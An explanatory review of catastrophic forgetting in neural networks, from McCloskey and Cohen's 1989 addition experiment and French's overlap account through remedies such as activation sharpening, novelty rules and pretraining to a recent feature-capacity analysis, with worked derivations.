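# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and the stability of explanations

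## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how was it found?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt, severe loss of what a neural network has learned when it trains on something new. Cognitive scientists drew attention to it in the late 1980s, when they were using small neural networks as models of human memory. Larger networks still have the problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of later work, notes that deep networks rival human intelligence in other ways but almost completely lack the human ability to keep learning without losing earlier skills.

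### How a network stores what it learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The networks in the early studies had three layers of units. The input layer held the question as numbers, the output layer held the answer, and the hidden layer between them had units whose meaning the designer did not fix in advance. Each hidden or output unit added up the weighted signals that reached it and converted the total into its activity, a value between 0 and 1. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside the network.

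Training is the search for weights that give the right answers. The standard method, backpropagation, starts from random weights. It runs an example through the network, compares each output unit with its target value, and adds up the squared differences to get an error score, E. Then it works backwards from the output layer and calculates, for every weight w, how much E would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

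change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. After many passes through the examples, the error comes close to zero. The score E covers only the examples currently in the training set. If an old example is removed, the error on it can rise without limit, and the method will not correct it.

In most such networks the representations are distributed, meaning that each input activates many hidden units and each hidden unit helps to represent many inputs. Similar inputs produce similar patterns of activity, so the network can generalise, or give sensible answers to inputs it was not trained on. It can also cope with inputs that are incomplete or slightly garbled. But the same set of weights holds everything the network has learned, so changing them to learn one fact can disturb the others.

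The order of training therefore matters. In interleaved training, old and new examples are mixed, so each adjustment has to suit all of them. In sequential training, the network learns one set of examples and then another, without returning to the first. Human learning is largely sequential. People meet many old facts again, but they do not need to review everything they know each time they learn something new.

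The stability–plasticity problem is how to build a system that learns new things without disrupting old ones, and it arises for any model of memory. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since adding an entry does not change existing ones, but it cannot generalise to cases it does not contain. A backpropagation network generalises well but is much less stable, and catastrophic forgetting is the extreme form of that instability.

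Explanations of a trained model's behaviour also depend on its weights. Such an explanation identifies what in the input, or in the network's internal activity, led to a particular output. It describes one set of weights, so a later update to those weights might make it wrong, possibly even where the model's answers stay the same.

### The addition experiment

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. Hetherington and Seidenberg described the design and rebuilt it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next, making 2,600 connections, all used for every sum.

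Each digit of the question took up 12 input units, and the remaining four input units showed the arithmetical operation. Twelve output units stood for the tens column of the answer and another 12 for the ones column. Three neighbouring units in a row of 12 encoded each digit, and the group moved along one place each time the digit went up by one, so the codes for 1 and 2 had two units in common. The inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 were therefore very similar, but they needed different answers.

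McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. They stopped when every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. Then they trained it on 17 "twos" sums, from 2+1 to 2+9 and from 1+2 to 9+2, and periodically tested it on the ones sums without retraining it on them.

The cognitive scientist Robert French gave the results in a 1999 review of the whole subject. Within one to five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by trial 15 the network could not produce a single correct answer from the first set. (Two sums, 1+2 and 2+1, belong to both sets. The final figure presumably leaves them out, since the network was still practising them.)

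McCloskey and Cohen also trained the same kind of network on interleaved problems, drawn at random from the full set of single-digit sums, and it learned them all. The network therefore had enough capacity for both the sums involving one and the sums involving two, but training on them in sequence did not produce weights that worked for both.

How sharply performance appears to fall depends partly on how it is scored. French described the early studies as using an exact-recognition criterion, which counts an old item as remembered only if every output unit is within 0.5 of its original target when the item is presented again. This is lenient for individual units, since roughly any activity above 0.5 is accepted for a target of 1, but an output with 23 of its 24 units correct still fails. The criterion also doesn't measure traces of the old learning that remain in the weights, so later researchers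 added savings, a measure of how much faster a network relearns forgotten material than it first learned it.

Hetherington and Seidenberg reported McCloskey and Cohen's results by a different rule, "best match", which counts an answer as correct if the output is closer to the right answer than to any other possible answer. By that rule, the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. This decline is slightly slower than French's summary suggests, but the outcome is much the same. In their own replication, averaged over five runs, Hetherington and Seidenberg split the two shared sums between the sets, which left 16 sums in each. The average number of ones answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five, which is about 18% and close to the 20% that French gave. The average error on the ones, which doesn't depend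 on a pass mark, rose from 0.038 to 0.734 in the first pass, so the collapse is not an artefact of a harsh test.

### Why this was a problem for models of memory

New learning can make people forget, too. Psychologists call this retroactive interference, and they had measured it long before anyone trained a network by backpropagation. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". The participants then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first list declined fairly gradually as they practised the second. They could still recall more than half of the first list even after their performance on the second had levelled off.

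McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task. Part of the input represented the syllable, and another part showed which of the two lists the experimenter was asking about, so the network had the information it needed to tell the lists apart. It lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right. When the input specified the first list, the output tended to resemble the response from the second. McCloskey and Cohen then changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained the network for longer on the first list, froze some of the weights, and altered the target values. None of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level.

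The fault might have been specific to arithmetic and word pairs. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, looked at a different kind of memory. ("Connectionist" is the usual term in cognitive science for neural network models.) In a recognition experiment, people study items one after another and then say whether a test item was among them. Ratcliff simulated this with multilayer encoder networks, which learn to reproduce each input at the output. A close copy indicates that the network has been trained on the item, and a poor copy indicates that the item is new.

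Ratcliff's networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in, just as McCloskey and Cohen's had. As learning went on, they also got worse at telling studied items from new ones, or alternately improved and declined, whereas people get better at this with more study. Ratcliff examined several variants, including a network that already had some memories stored before the experiment and one that received information about context, but none solved either problem. He concluded that the results limit the use of such models for human memory and for any task in which the information is not all available during learning.

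French credited these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention. Both suggested that the limitation might be fundamental. French compared it with the one Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert demonstrated in 1969 for the perceptron, an earlier and simpler kind of network.

### Why nobody had noticed

According to French, the problem took more than five years to come to light. McCloskey and Cohen thought this was because researchers already knew that new learning could disrupt old learning in these networks, but sometimes described the effect as mild or easy to avoid. Few people therefore looked into it, and nobody had realised how bad it could be.

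The usual way of training networks also helped to hide catastrophic forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that most earlier simulations had drawn examples from the complete set throughout training. In a model of reading, for instance, every word was available from the first pass to the last. Networks trained this way never had to retain old examples while training only on new ones.

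McCloskey and Cohen had chosen sequential training because it seemed closer to the way children learn arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg disagreed, because children's practice sheets mix new problems with earlier ones. They trained a network in five overlapping stages, gradually introducing harder sums while phasing out the easier ones. The last stage did not include the ones. After 35 further passes without them, comprising 2,730 trials on other sums, the network still answered an average of 11.8 of the 13 ones correctly, or 91%.

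This is good evidence that the size of the loss depends heavily on the training schedule, but it does not eliminate the problem, as Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged. They agreed that interference is massive when the sets are trained in strict blocks, and they described their own simulations as a few points in a very large space of possible models. They also accepted that recognition experiments of the kind Ratcliff simulated do present items in strict sequence, so the objection that the training is unrealistic is weaker there. The gentler schedule also works only if the old examples are still available and training continues to use them for a while.

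Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in networks more modern than those of the 1980s. Ashley (2020), in *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a simple network of a more modern design on images of handwritten digits. The network learned to tell ones from twos and threes from fours in separate phases, and it showed severe catastrophic forgetting. Ashley also compared four common optimisers, the algorithms that turn the calculated errors into changes of weight, and found that they led to significantly different amounts of forgetting in the same network. A single figure for how much a network forgets therefore means little without the details of its training.

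### French's review

By 1993 the subject had its own workshop, which French summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. Participants discussed the causes of the interference, techniques for reducing it, how those techniques affected a network's ability to generalise, and how far anyone could predict when it would occur. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, covered the decade of work after the first two papers. Writing in a cognitive science journal, French judged models by the psychological standard that a plausible model of human cognition should forget gradually, as people do.

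In the review, French also asked whether any animal forgets the way these networks do, and described experiments on rats that had learned to press a lever for food after a fixed delay. Some rats learned a delay of 40 seconds, then one of 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8. Other rats learned both delays during the same period and could later switch between them rapidly. French thought it reasonable to conclude that the 8-second training had erased the first group's memory of the 40-second delay, but left open which animals forget this way and under what conditions.

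French limited the review to networks in which all the learned items share a single set of weights, wholly or in part, and the weights multiply the signals. This very broad class includes the standard backpropagation network, but French noted that it does not include every possible design. Within it, French traced catastrophic forgetting to the overlap between the representations of different items, which also allows these networks to generalise. The review examined whether a network still gives the right answers, but not what happens to an explanation of those answers when the weights change, a question that comes from later work.

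## Why does new learning overwrite old learning, on French's account?

French gave his explanation of catastrophic forgetting before the 1999 review. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), he called the forgetting "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations" and predicted that reducing the overlap would reduce it.

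French's argument starts from two extremes: a lookup table, which is stable but cannot generalise, and a fully distributed network, in which items share weights. Because of this sharing, what the network learns about one item carries over to others, even where this does harm. French concluded that no design could have the full benefit of both, and recommended "semi-distributed" representations, which use enough units to allow generalisation but few enough to keep most items apart.

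French pointed to two existing models that worked this way. Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory has a million storage locations and writes each 1,000-bit string to roughly 1,000 of them. New strings do little damage to old ones until the memory fills up, at somewhat less than 100,000 strings. After that, old strings degrade and new ones are not stored properly. In ALCOVE, John Kruschke's model of how people learn categories, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its position, and its activity falls off steeply with distance. Widening the region to which each unit responds makes the representations overlap more and increases interference. ALCOVE is the better evidence for French's thesis because changing a single setting changes both the overlap and the interference. But both models differ from a standard backpropagation network in several ways, so French still had to show the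 effect in such a network.

### How one correction spreads to another item

French defined activation overlap to measure how much the hidden-layer patterns for two inputs overlap. He took the smaller of each hidden unit's activities under the two inputs, then averaged these values over all the units. The table shows the two patterns, a and b, from his example with four hidden units, along with two columns used in the next step.

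| Hidden unit | First pattern, a | Second pattern, b | Smaller of the two | a × b | b × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The activation overlap is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. French suggested that the interference between two items is directly proportional to this overlap, but did not derive the relation. A short derivation for a simplified network gives a similar relation.

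Suppose the hidden layer feeds a single linear output unit, which multiplies each hidden unit's activity by its weight and adds the results. Its output for the first pattern, a, is then the dot product w·a, where w is the vector of weights. Suppose also that the network already gives the right output for a, that its output for b is too low by an error e, and that the hidden patterns stay fixed.

Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of the unit behind it, so the change in the weights is c × e × b, where c depends on the learning rate. This raises the output for b by c × e × (b·b). To remove the whole error in one step, c must equal 1/(b·b). The same change in the weights also moves the output for a, by

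e × (a·b)/(b·b) = e × 0.96/1.08 ≈ 0.89e

So correcting the output for the second item moves the output for the first off its target by almost nine-tenths as much. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because many small steps in the direction of b add up to the same total. If the patterns are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the dot product is zero and the first output doesn't move.

The same figure also measures generalisation. If the network's answer for a had also been too low by e, practice on b would have removed 89% of that error without further training on a. The effect is harmful only when the two items need different answers, as 1+5 and 2+5 did in McCloskey and Cohen's addition task.

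The network in this example forgets even though it has room for both patterns. It has four weights and only two patterns to satisfy, so some settings of the weights give the right output for both. Interleaved training can find them, though slowly. Correcting b disturbs a, and correcting a then disturbs b again, but each such round leaves the error on b about 2% smaller, so halving it takes about 36 rounds. Sequential training stops halfway through the first round, after correcting b. French pointed out that in larger networks, too, a single new item can wreck everything learned so far, even when the network is nowhere near its storage capacity.

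The dot product is related to activation overlap but isn't the same measure. For activities between 0 and 1, each is zero exactly when no unit is active in both patterns. Otherwise they can differ. The patterns (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 1, 1) also have an activation overlap of 0.3, but correcting the output for the second changes the output for the first by only about 0.26e. French's "directly proportional" is therefore best read as a rule of thumb.

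The formula also includes the size of the error, which activation overlap leaves out. French added this factor in the 1993 workshop summary, writing that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large error at the output. In real networks, the weights between the input and the hidden layer also change, so the representation of the old item shifts along with the weights that turn it into an answer.

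### Activation sharpening

To test the thesis, French needed a way to reduce overlap in an otherwise ordinary network. The method, activation sharpening, makes a few hidden units more active for each input and the rest less active. With k as the number of units to sharpen, each training step runs as follows:

1. Feed the input forward to the hidden layer and record the activities.
2. Raise the activity of the k most active units, using new = old + α(1 − old), and lower all the others, using new = old − α × old. The sharpening factor, α, was 0.2.
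3. Treat the difference between the old and the sharpened activities as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights between the input and the hidden layer.
4. Run the input through the whole network and train it on the target output in the usual way.

One step of one-unit sharpening gives the pattern (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) a target of (0.16, 0.08, 0.92, 0.08). Over many steps, activity concentrates in one unit. This should help because, as derived above, the weight from a nearly inactive unit hardly changes, so a new item mainly alters the weights of its own few active units. French combined a fairly high sharpening factor with a learning rate of 0.2 or less so that new representations would sharpen before they could do much damage.

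Sharpening also continues after the network has learned an item. French hoped this would fix another fault of standard networks, which forget an association practised 1,000 times as quickly as one practised 100 times.

The test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. French trained it on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and then tested it on one of the original eleven. The network always did badly on this first test. The largest error on any output unit was almost always above 0.95, and the average error was above 0.5. French then counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn the old association.

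Over twenty runs, the standard network took an average of 330 cycles. The average fell to 81 with one unit sharpened and 53 with two, then rose to 175 with three, 326 with four and 346 with five. With more than five, the network did significantly worse than the standard one. Activation overlap followed roughly the same pattern, and French took this as evidence that the overlap was responsible.

Counting the possible representations explains much of the pattern. With one active unit out of eight, there are only eight distinct representations, so some of the eleven associations must share one. Two active units give 28 representations and three give 56, but representations with more active units overlap more. Two sets of three units picked at random from the eight share 1.1 units on average, and two sets of four share two. French proposed sharpening the smallest number of units that gives more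 combinations than there are inputs. For this network that number is two, which also gave the best result.

This is reasonable support for the thesis, but it comes from one very small network. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the slower averages would be too low if any run reached that limit. French also measured relearning time, not immediate recall, and gave no figures for how long each version took to learn an association the first time. Some of the gain might therefore come from sharpened networks learning faster in general.

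### What sparse coding costs

Activation sharpening produces sparse representations, in which few units are active at once. Two years later, in the workshop summary, French reported that the method did not work for large datasets, because concentrating activity in a few units leaves too few distinct representations for all the data.

French (1994) showed in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* that sparse representations can even make forgetting worse. The four-unit example suggests one way this could happen. Sharpening helps only if different items settle on different units, but the third unit is the most active in both patterns, so one-unit sharpening would drive both towards (0, 0, 1, 0). Their activation overlap would fall from 0.3 to 0.25, but the share of each correction that spills over would rise from 0.89 to 1.

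It is less clear whether sparse coding also damages generalisation. French thought it likely, since sharpening forces the input through a bottleneck and loses information. According to French's summary, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky reported simulations at the 1993 workshop in which activation sharpening and similar methods reduced forgetting without harming generalisation. Generalisation did suffer in models that reduced overlap by narrowing the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds. By 1999 French was again describing poorer generalisation as a drawback of sparse coding, along with a poorer ability to tell old items from new ones. The harm probably depends on how a method achieves sparseness, and these small simulations don't establish how large it is.

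Another approach is to keep the representations distributed but make them orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. If activities range from 0 to 1, two patterns are orthogonal only when they have no active unit in common. If activities can also be negative, every unit can be active in both patterns. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are orthogonal, though both use all four units. Lewandowsky applied this idea to the inputs, replacing the usual 0s and 1s with −1s and 1s, which significantly reduced forgetting.

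French next proposed prototype biasing, in which a separate network learns a typical hidden pattern for each target output. Training pulls a new item's representation towards the prototype for its target and pushes it away from the previous item's representation, by an amount that depends on how much their targets differ. Items with similar targets can therefore stay close, where overlap is useful, while items with different targets move apart. This makes the trade-off that French had called inevitable in 1991 look less strict, because it depends on which items overlap as well as how much. French later moved on to pairs of networks that exchange pseudopatterns, which are random inputs matched with a network's own outputs.

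### Weight cliffs

Overlap explains how a correction for one item affects another, and by 1999 French had added an explanation of why the damage is so severe. Each possible setting of the weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training on the first set of items takes the network to a point where it gets them all right, and training on the second set moves it to another point. French argued that this move would not be disastrous if performance on the first set changed smoothly and predictably with distance. Catastrophic forgetting therefore suggested that the space contains "weight cliffs", where even a short move ruins what the network has learned.

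French found confirmation in an experiment by Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*. Their network had two input units, two hidden units and one output unit, with nine weights in total, counting the constant term that each hidden or output unit adds to its total input. The task was exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Kolen and Pollack fixed seven of the starting weights and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They trained the network from each of the 40,000 starting points, for up to 200 passes through the four examples, and mapped how long it took to learn.

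On the maps, some starting points led quickly to a solution while others very close by led to none within the limit, and magnifying a complicated region revealed more complicated detail. In another experiment, on the simpler function "or", the researchers sorted the networks by the signs of their nine weights after training. They found 37 types, and almost identical starting points could lead to different types.

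These experiments did not directly test for cliffs, where a small change in the weights destroys much of the earlier learning. None of the networks learned a second task, and Kolen and Pollack recorded only how long training took and where it ended. They attributed the jagged boundaries to the number of possible solutions, the size of the training steps and the non-linearity of the method. These factors concern the path that training follows, which can be erratic even if the error changes smoothly from point to point. The findings are more relevant to relearning, since they suggest that a small change in the weights could greatly change the time a network needs to return to a solution.

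"Weight cliffs" are therefore French's inference. They may well exist in some networks, but severe forgetting doesn't require them. The single linear output has no cliffs, and its old answer still moves by 0.89 of the correction.

### Blaming the learning rule

Other researchers accepted that catastrophic forgetting was real but explained it differently. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, argued that the architecture was sound and that backpropagation caused the problem. Standard training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. But half of all possible directions reduce that error, so training could follow one that also preserves earlier learning.

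Kortge worked with encoder networks like Ratcliff's, which copy their input. If such a network has already learned part of a pattern, it reproduces that part well, so the difference between input and output shows roughly what is new. Kortge called this difference a novelty vector. The new rule uses novelty instead of activity to calculate weight changes, so weights leading from the familiar parts of a pattern hardly change.

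In the main test, a network with 32 input, 16 hidden and 32 output units learned 15 patterns in sequence. With random patterns, the novelty rule produced less forgetting than backpropagation, but backpropagation also improved a great deal when Kortge made the network larger. The second test used distorted copies of a single pattern, in which each element had a one-in-four chance of being flipped. On these similar items, a larger backpropagation network forgot at least as much as a small one, while the novelty rule still showed very little interference. Kortge also tested the networks on an item they had never seen, so the result isn't simply due to a network copying any input well.

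Kortge's explanation is largely compatible with French's. If the rule changes the weights along a novelty vector n instead of along b, then correcting the output for b by e changes the output for a by e × (a·n)/(b·n). This change is zero when n is orthogonal to a. Kortge chose novelty vectors because they tend to be orthogonal to familiar patterns, and French later described the rule as another way of reducing overlap. Kortge's diagnosis adds that the representations themselves can still overlap, as long as the weights do not change along the directions they share.

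Kortge's rule slows learning, and the slowdown is large for French's two patterns. The part of b that is orthogonal to a is so small that correcting b through it alone requires a weight change about seven times as large as the standard one. A change that large could disturb other items that are not orthogonal to n. Kortge acknowledged the loss of speed, and also found in preliminary runs that the rule was worse than backpropagation at storing information in small networks when each pattern was trained extensively. The rule's definition of novelty also limits its use, because it requires the output to be a copy of the input. In a network that does addition, for example, subtracting the output from the input would be meaningless.

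### Blaming the weights

A more radical proposal came from adaptive resonance theory (ART), a family of networks associated with Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter. An ART network compares each input with what it has stored and, if nothing is similar, assigns the input to an unused unit. This protects old items much as a lookup table does. Carpenter wanted to know whether a network could provide the same protection while spreading activity over many units.

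In *Spatial Pattern Learning, Catastrophic Forgetting and Optimal Rules of Synaptic Transmission*, Carpenter compared three rules for how connections transmit signals in a network called the distributed outstar. Under the usual product rule, a weight multiplies the signal. Under one of the two alternatives, the threshold rule, each connection subtracts a stored threshold from the activity and passes on whatever remains. All three rules were equivalent when only one sending unit was active at a time, but catastrophic forgetting could occur when activity was distributed across units, and only the threshold rule prevented it. Carpenter conjectured that for such networks a threshold is a better unit of long-term memory than a weight.

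Carpenter found forgetting only when activity was distributed, which agrees with French's finding about when forgetting happens. But changing how signals combine was enough to stop it, which contradicts the stronger claim that distributed activity must lead to forgetting. However, the distributed outstar uses its own learning rule instead of backpropagation, so the result doesn't show whether thresholds would prevent forgetting in a network like McCloskey and Cohen's. French's thesis remains the better-supported account for networks with ordinary weights.

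### Pretraining and catastrophic remembering

Nearly all the early experiments began with random weights, whereas people bring a lifetime of knowledge to any new list of words. To give a network some comparable background, McRae and Hetherington trained it on many items of the same type as those in the experiment before starting the sequential task. According to French, the pretrained network showed virtually no catastrophic forgetting, as measured by how quickly it relearned the old items.

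This result shows that sequential training does not always cause catastrophic forgetting in a backpropagation network, but it does not refute the overlap thesis. In Hetherington's explanation, prior knowledge constrains how the network represents new items, so that they overlap less with one another than they would in an untrained network. French's later explanation is that a good sample of items from a regular domain teaches the network the underlying rules, so a new item that follows those rules needs little correction. In the formula, Hetherington's mechanism reduces the dot product and French's reduces the error e, so both could be right. Either way, the benefit depends on structure that the old and new items share, so pretraining should help much less with arbitrary pairs such as "dax" and "regal", where the answer can't be predicted from other pairs.

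In *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022), Ramasesh and colleagues found that large pretrained image and language networks were significantly more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from scratch. Resistance grew with the size of the network and of the pretraining dataset.

Sharkey and Sharkey (1995), in *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference*, concluded from formal analysis and simulations that interference can vanish entirely if the items come from a function the network can learn, and if the network has seen either a representative sample or enough successive sets. But a network that has learned the general rule can no longer distinguish items it has studied from items it has not, which is a drawback for a recognition memory. They called this catastrophic remembering.

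Ratcliff's encoder networks, which classed an item as familiar if they could reproduce it accurately, show how this happens. A network that has learned to copy enough different patterns has in effect learned to copy any pattern. It reproduces every studied item perfectly and classes it as familiar, but it does the same for items it was never trained on. Such a network would appear to have solved the problem of forgetting if it were tested only on old items, but it is useless as a record of which items it was trained on. In 1999 French wrote that existing memory models of this kind had no immediate answer to this problem.

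Sharkey and Sharkey found that more localised solutions, in which separate parts of the network handle separate parts of the task, kept the ability to discriminate, but new training easily disrupted them. The only design they could formally guarantee against both disruption and loss of discrimination was essentially a lookup table built as a neural network. It needed a lot of memory, though by their reckoning no more than the other remedies.

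## Is forgotten knowledge destroyed, or can the network no longer read it?

When a network fails on old questions, it may have lost the knowledge it needs to answer them, or the knowledge may still be in the weights in a form that the rest of the network no longer turns into the right answer. McCloskey and Cohen's recall test could not distinguish these cases because it measured only the network's answers. The difference affects repair, since a little training may restore hidden knowledge, but the network has to relearn destroyed knowledge from scratch.

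### Savings

The oldest way to look for hidden knowledge is to measure savings, meaning how much faster relearning is because of earlier learning. Hetherington and Seidenberg took this idea from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus and applied it to the addition network. They trained the network for 40 passes on the ones and then 40 on the twos, after which it got only 12.5% of the ones right. Then they retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three passes and 97.5% after five.

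Over the first five passes, the network learned the threes, which served as a control, about as fast as it relearned the ones. Most of the early recovery therefore can't have come from a memory of the ones in particular. The network had probably kept something more general from its 80 passes of addition, such as how the codes for neighbouring digits relate.

Over the first 25 passes, however, the ones had significantly lower errors than the threes. Hetherington and Seidenberg also trained a fresh network on both sets from the start and found them equally hard, so the difference came from the earlier practice. The network had kept some of what it learned about the ones, but less than the jump from 12.5% to 86.3% suggests.

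Savings soon became the usual measure. According to French, all the contributors to the 1993 workshop summary used it to measure how much a network had actually forgotten. But in 1999 French wrote that later work had also found catastrophic forgetting that was not of this shallow, quickly reversible kind.

### Rats that relearned from scratch

The lever-pressing rats in French's review showed no savings when they learned the two delays in sequence. *Modeling time perception in rats* (French and Ferrara, 1999) describes the experiment in more detail. No food came in 15% of trials, and the researchers recorded when the rats pressed fastest, which shows when they most expected food.

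Fifteen rats trained with a 40-second delay for 14 days, then with an 8-second delay for 10 days, and then with the 40-second delay again. Over 25 later sessions that mixed the two delays at random, their pressing developed two peaks, at about 8 and 40 seconds. The rats could switch quickly between the delays only after this mixed training.

The same 15 rats went through both kinds of training, always with the mixed kind second, so they had had more practice by the time they made the fast switches. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because French and Ferrara cited an earlier study in which repeated switching between delays brought no real improvement in speed. But slow switching doesn't prove that the old memory was gone, because a rat might remember the 40-second delay and still need many trials to find out that it applies again.

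French and Ferrara also simulated the experiment with a small backpropagation network, which let them match the amount of training. One network learned the two delays in alternating blocks, and another learned them together over the same number of sessions. Both then had eight sessions with only the 8-second delay, which was enough for both to stop responding at 40 seconds. When the 40-second delay returned, the first network's error jumped to 0.7 and stayed above 0.4 for several sessions, while the second network's error barely rose.

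Just before the switch, the two networks gave the same answer at 40 seconds, so a test of their answers would not have shown that only one of them could recover the old response almost at once. French and Ferrara suggested that learning the delays in sequence had produced representations that overlapped more.

### Features and the room they have

Savings can show that something has survived, but not what or where it is. To find that out, researchers have to look at the activity inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as a change in how a network encodes individual features, which are concepts or patterns such as a colour or a curved edge.

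Their account assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity of a layer. For an input x, the layer's list of unit activities is a sum of feature vectors:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in the input. The direction of φᵢ identifies the feature in the layer, and its length sets how strongly the layer encodes the feature. Later parts of the network extract the feature with a readout, which can be modelled as a vector rᵢ chosen so that rᵢ·a(x) is close to fᵢ(x).

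A layer can encode more features than it has units if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. French's activation overlap compared the patterns for two whole inputs, whereas here the overlap is between the features that make up those patterns. Masip and colleagues measured how much of a layer each feature has to itself with a quantity from earlier work, allocated capacity:

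Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features in the layer, including feature i. Capacity is 1 if the feature is orthogonal to all the others, and it falls towards 0 as the feature overlaps more with them. The table shows this calculation for two features in a layer with two units.

| State of the layer | φ₁ | φ₂ | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
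| Second feature turns towards the first | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| First feature also shrinks by half | (0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Both original features turn by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, φ₁·φ₁ = 1 and φ₁·φ₂ = 0.6, so C₁ = 1/(1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.74.

### Three ways to lose a feature

Each of the last three rows illustrates one of the routes to forgetting that Masip and colleagues identified. The first of these shows overlap. After the second feature has turned, the original readout for the first feature, (1, 0), gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, so the second feature now contaminates the signal.

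The second route is fading, in which a feature's vector becomes shorter. Fading reduces capacity only if the feature overlaps with others. If the first feature had shrunk while still orthogonal to the second, its capacity would have stayed at 1 until it disappeared. A feature can also lose capacity because an overlapping neighbour becomes stronger.

The third route is readout misalignment. In the last row, both features keep their full capacity, but the old readout (1, 0) now gives −f₂, which contains no information about the first feature. Changing the readout to (0, 1) fully recovers the first feature. Misalignment can also occur without rotation. If a feature vector doubles in length, the old readout gives a signal twice as strong as the one the later layers were trained on.

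Masip and colleagues concluded that later layers can recover from misalignment by adjusting their readouts, but cannot recover lost capacity. However, a readout can still recover a feature exactly after the feature has lost some capacity. In the second row of the table, the readout (1, −0.75) gives exactly f₁, although the feature's capacity is only 0.74. In the third row, (2, −1.5) does the same. These readouts are more sensitive to noise because they are 1.25 and 2.5 times as long as the original, and they amplify random variation in the layer by the same factors.

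Exact recovery becomes impossible if a third feature points in another direction in the same plane, because no readout of one feature can ignore the other two. Masip and colleagues had this situation in mind, with more features than units. Lower capacity therefore makes a feature harder to read, but a realigned readout may still recover some or all of it, depending on how many features share the layer and how often they are active together.

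### Which tasks do the damage

To find out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the features are known in advance. A single layer encodes them, and a readout w combines them into an answer, ŷ. Each task has its own readout. When the network trains on a new task with correct answers y, the average change in each feature vector is

change in φᵢ = −η × average of [(ŷ − y) × fᵢ] × w

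where η is the learning rate and the average runs over the new task's examples. (Masip and colleagues wrote the bracket out in terms of how often features occur together and how well each one predicts the answer, but the two forms are equivalent.)

The old task's features are best preserved when they never occur in the new task, because fᵢ is then always zero and their vectors do not move. Some training methods change the vectors anyway. For example, weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes unused features fade.

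In the worst case, the tasks use the same features in conflicting ways, so a feature that counted towards "yes" in the old task counts towards "no" in the new one. The error is then large whenever the feature is active. The new readout could resolve the conflict alone, but training changes the features and the readout together. A feature that is active but irrelevant to the new task is also at risk, because the new training doesn't reward keeping it.

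Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a model that squeezed 80 features into 20 units and learned five tasks in turn. They scored forgetting from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The score was close to zero when the tasks used separate features. When the tasks shared all their features, it was 0.21 if the features played the same role in each task, 0.33 if their roles were opposed, and 0.36 if the old features were irrelevant to the new task.

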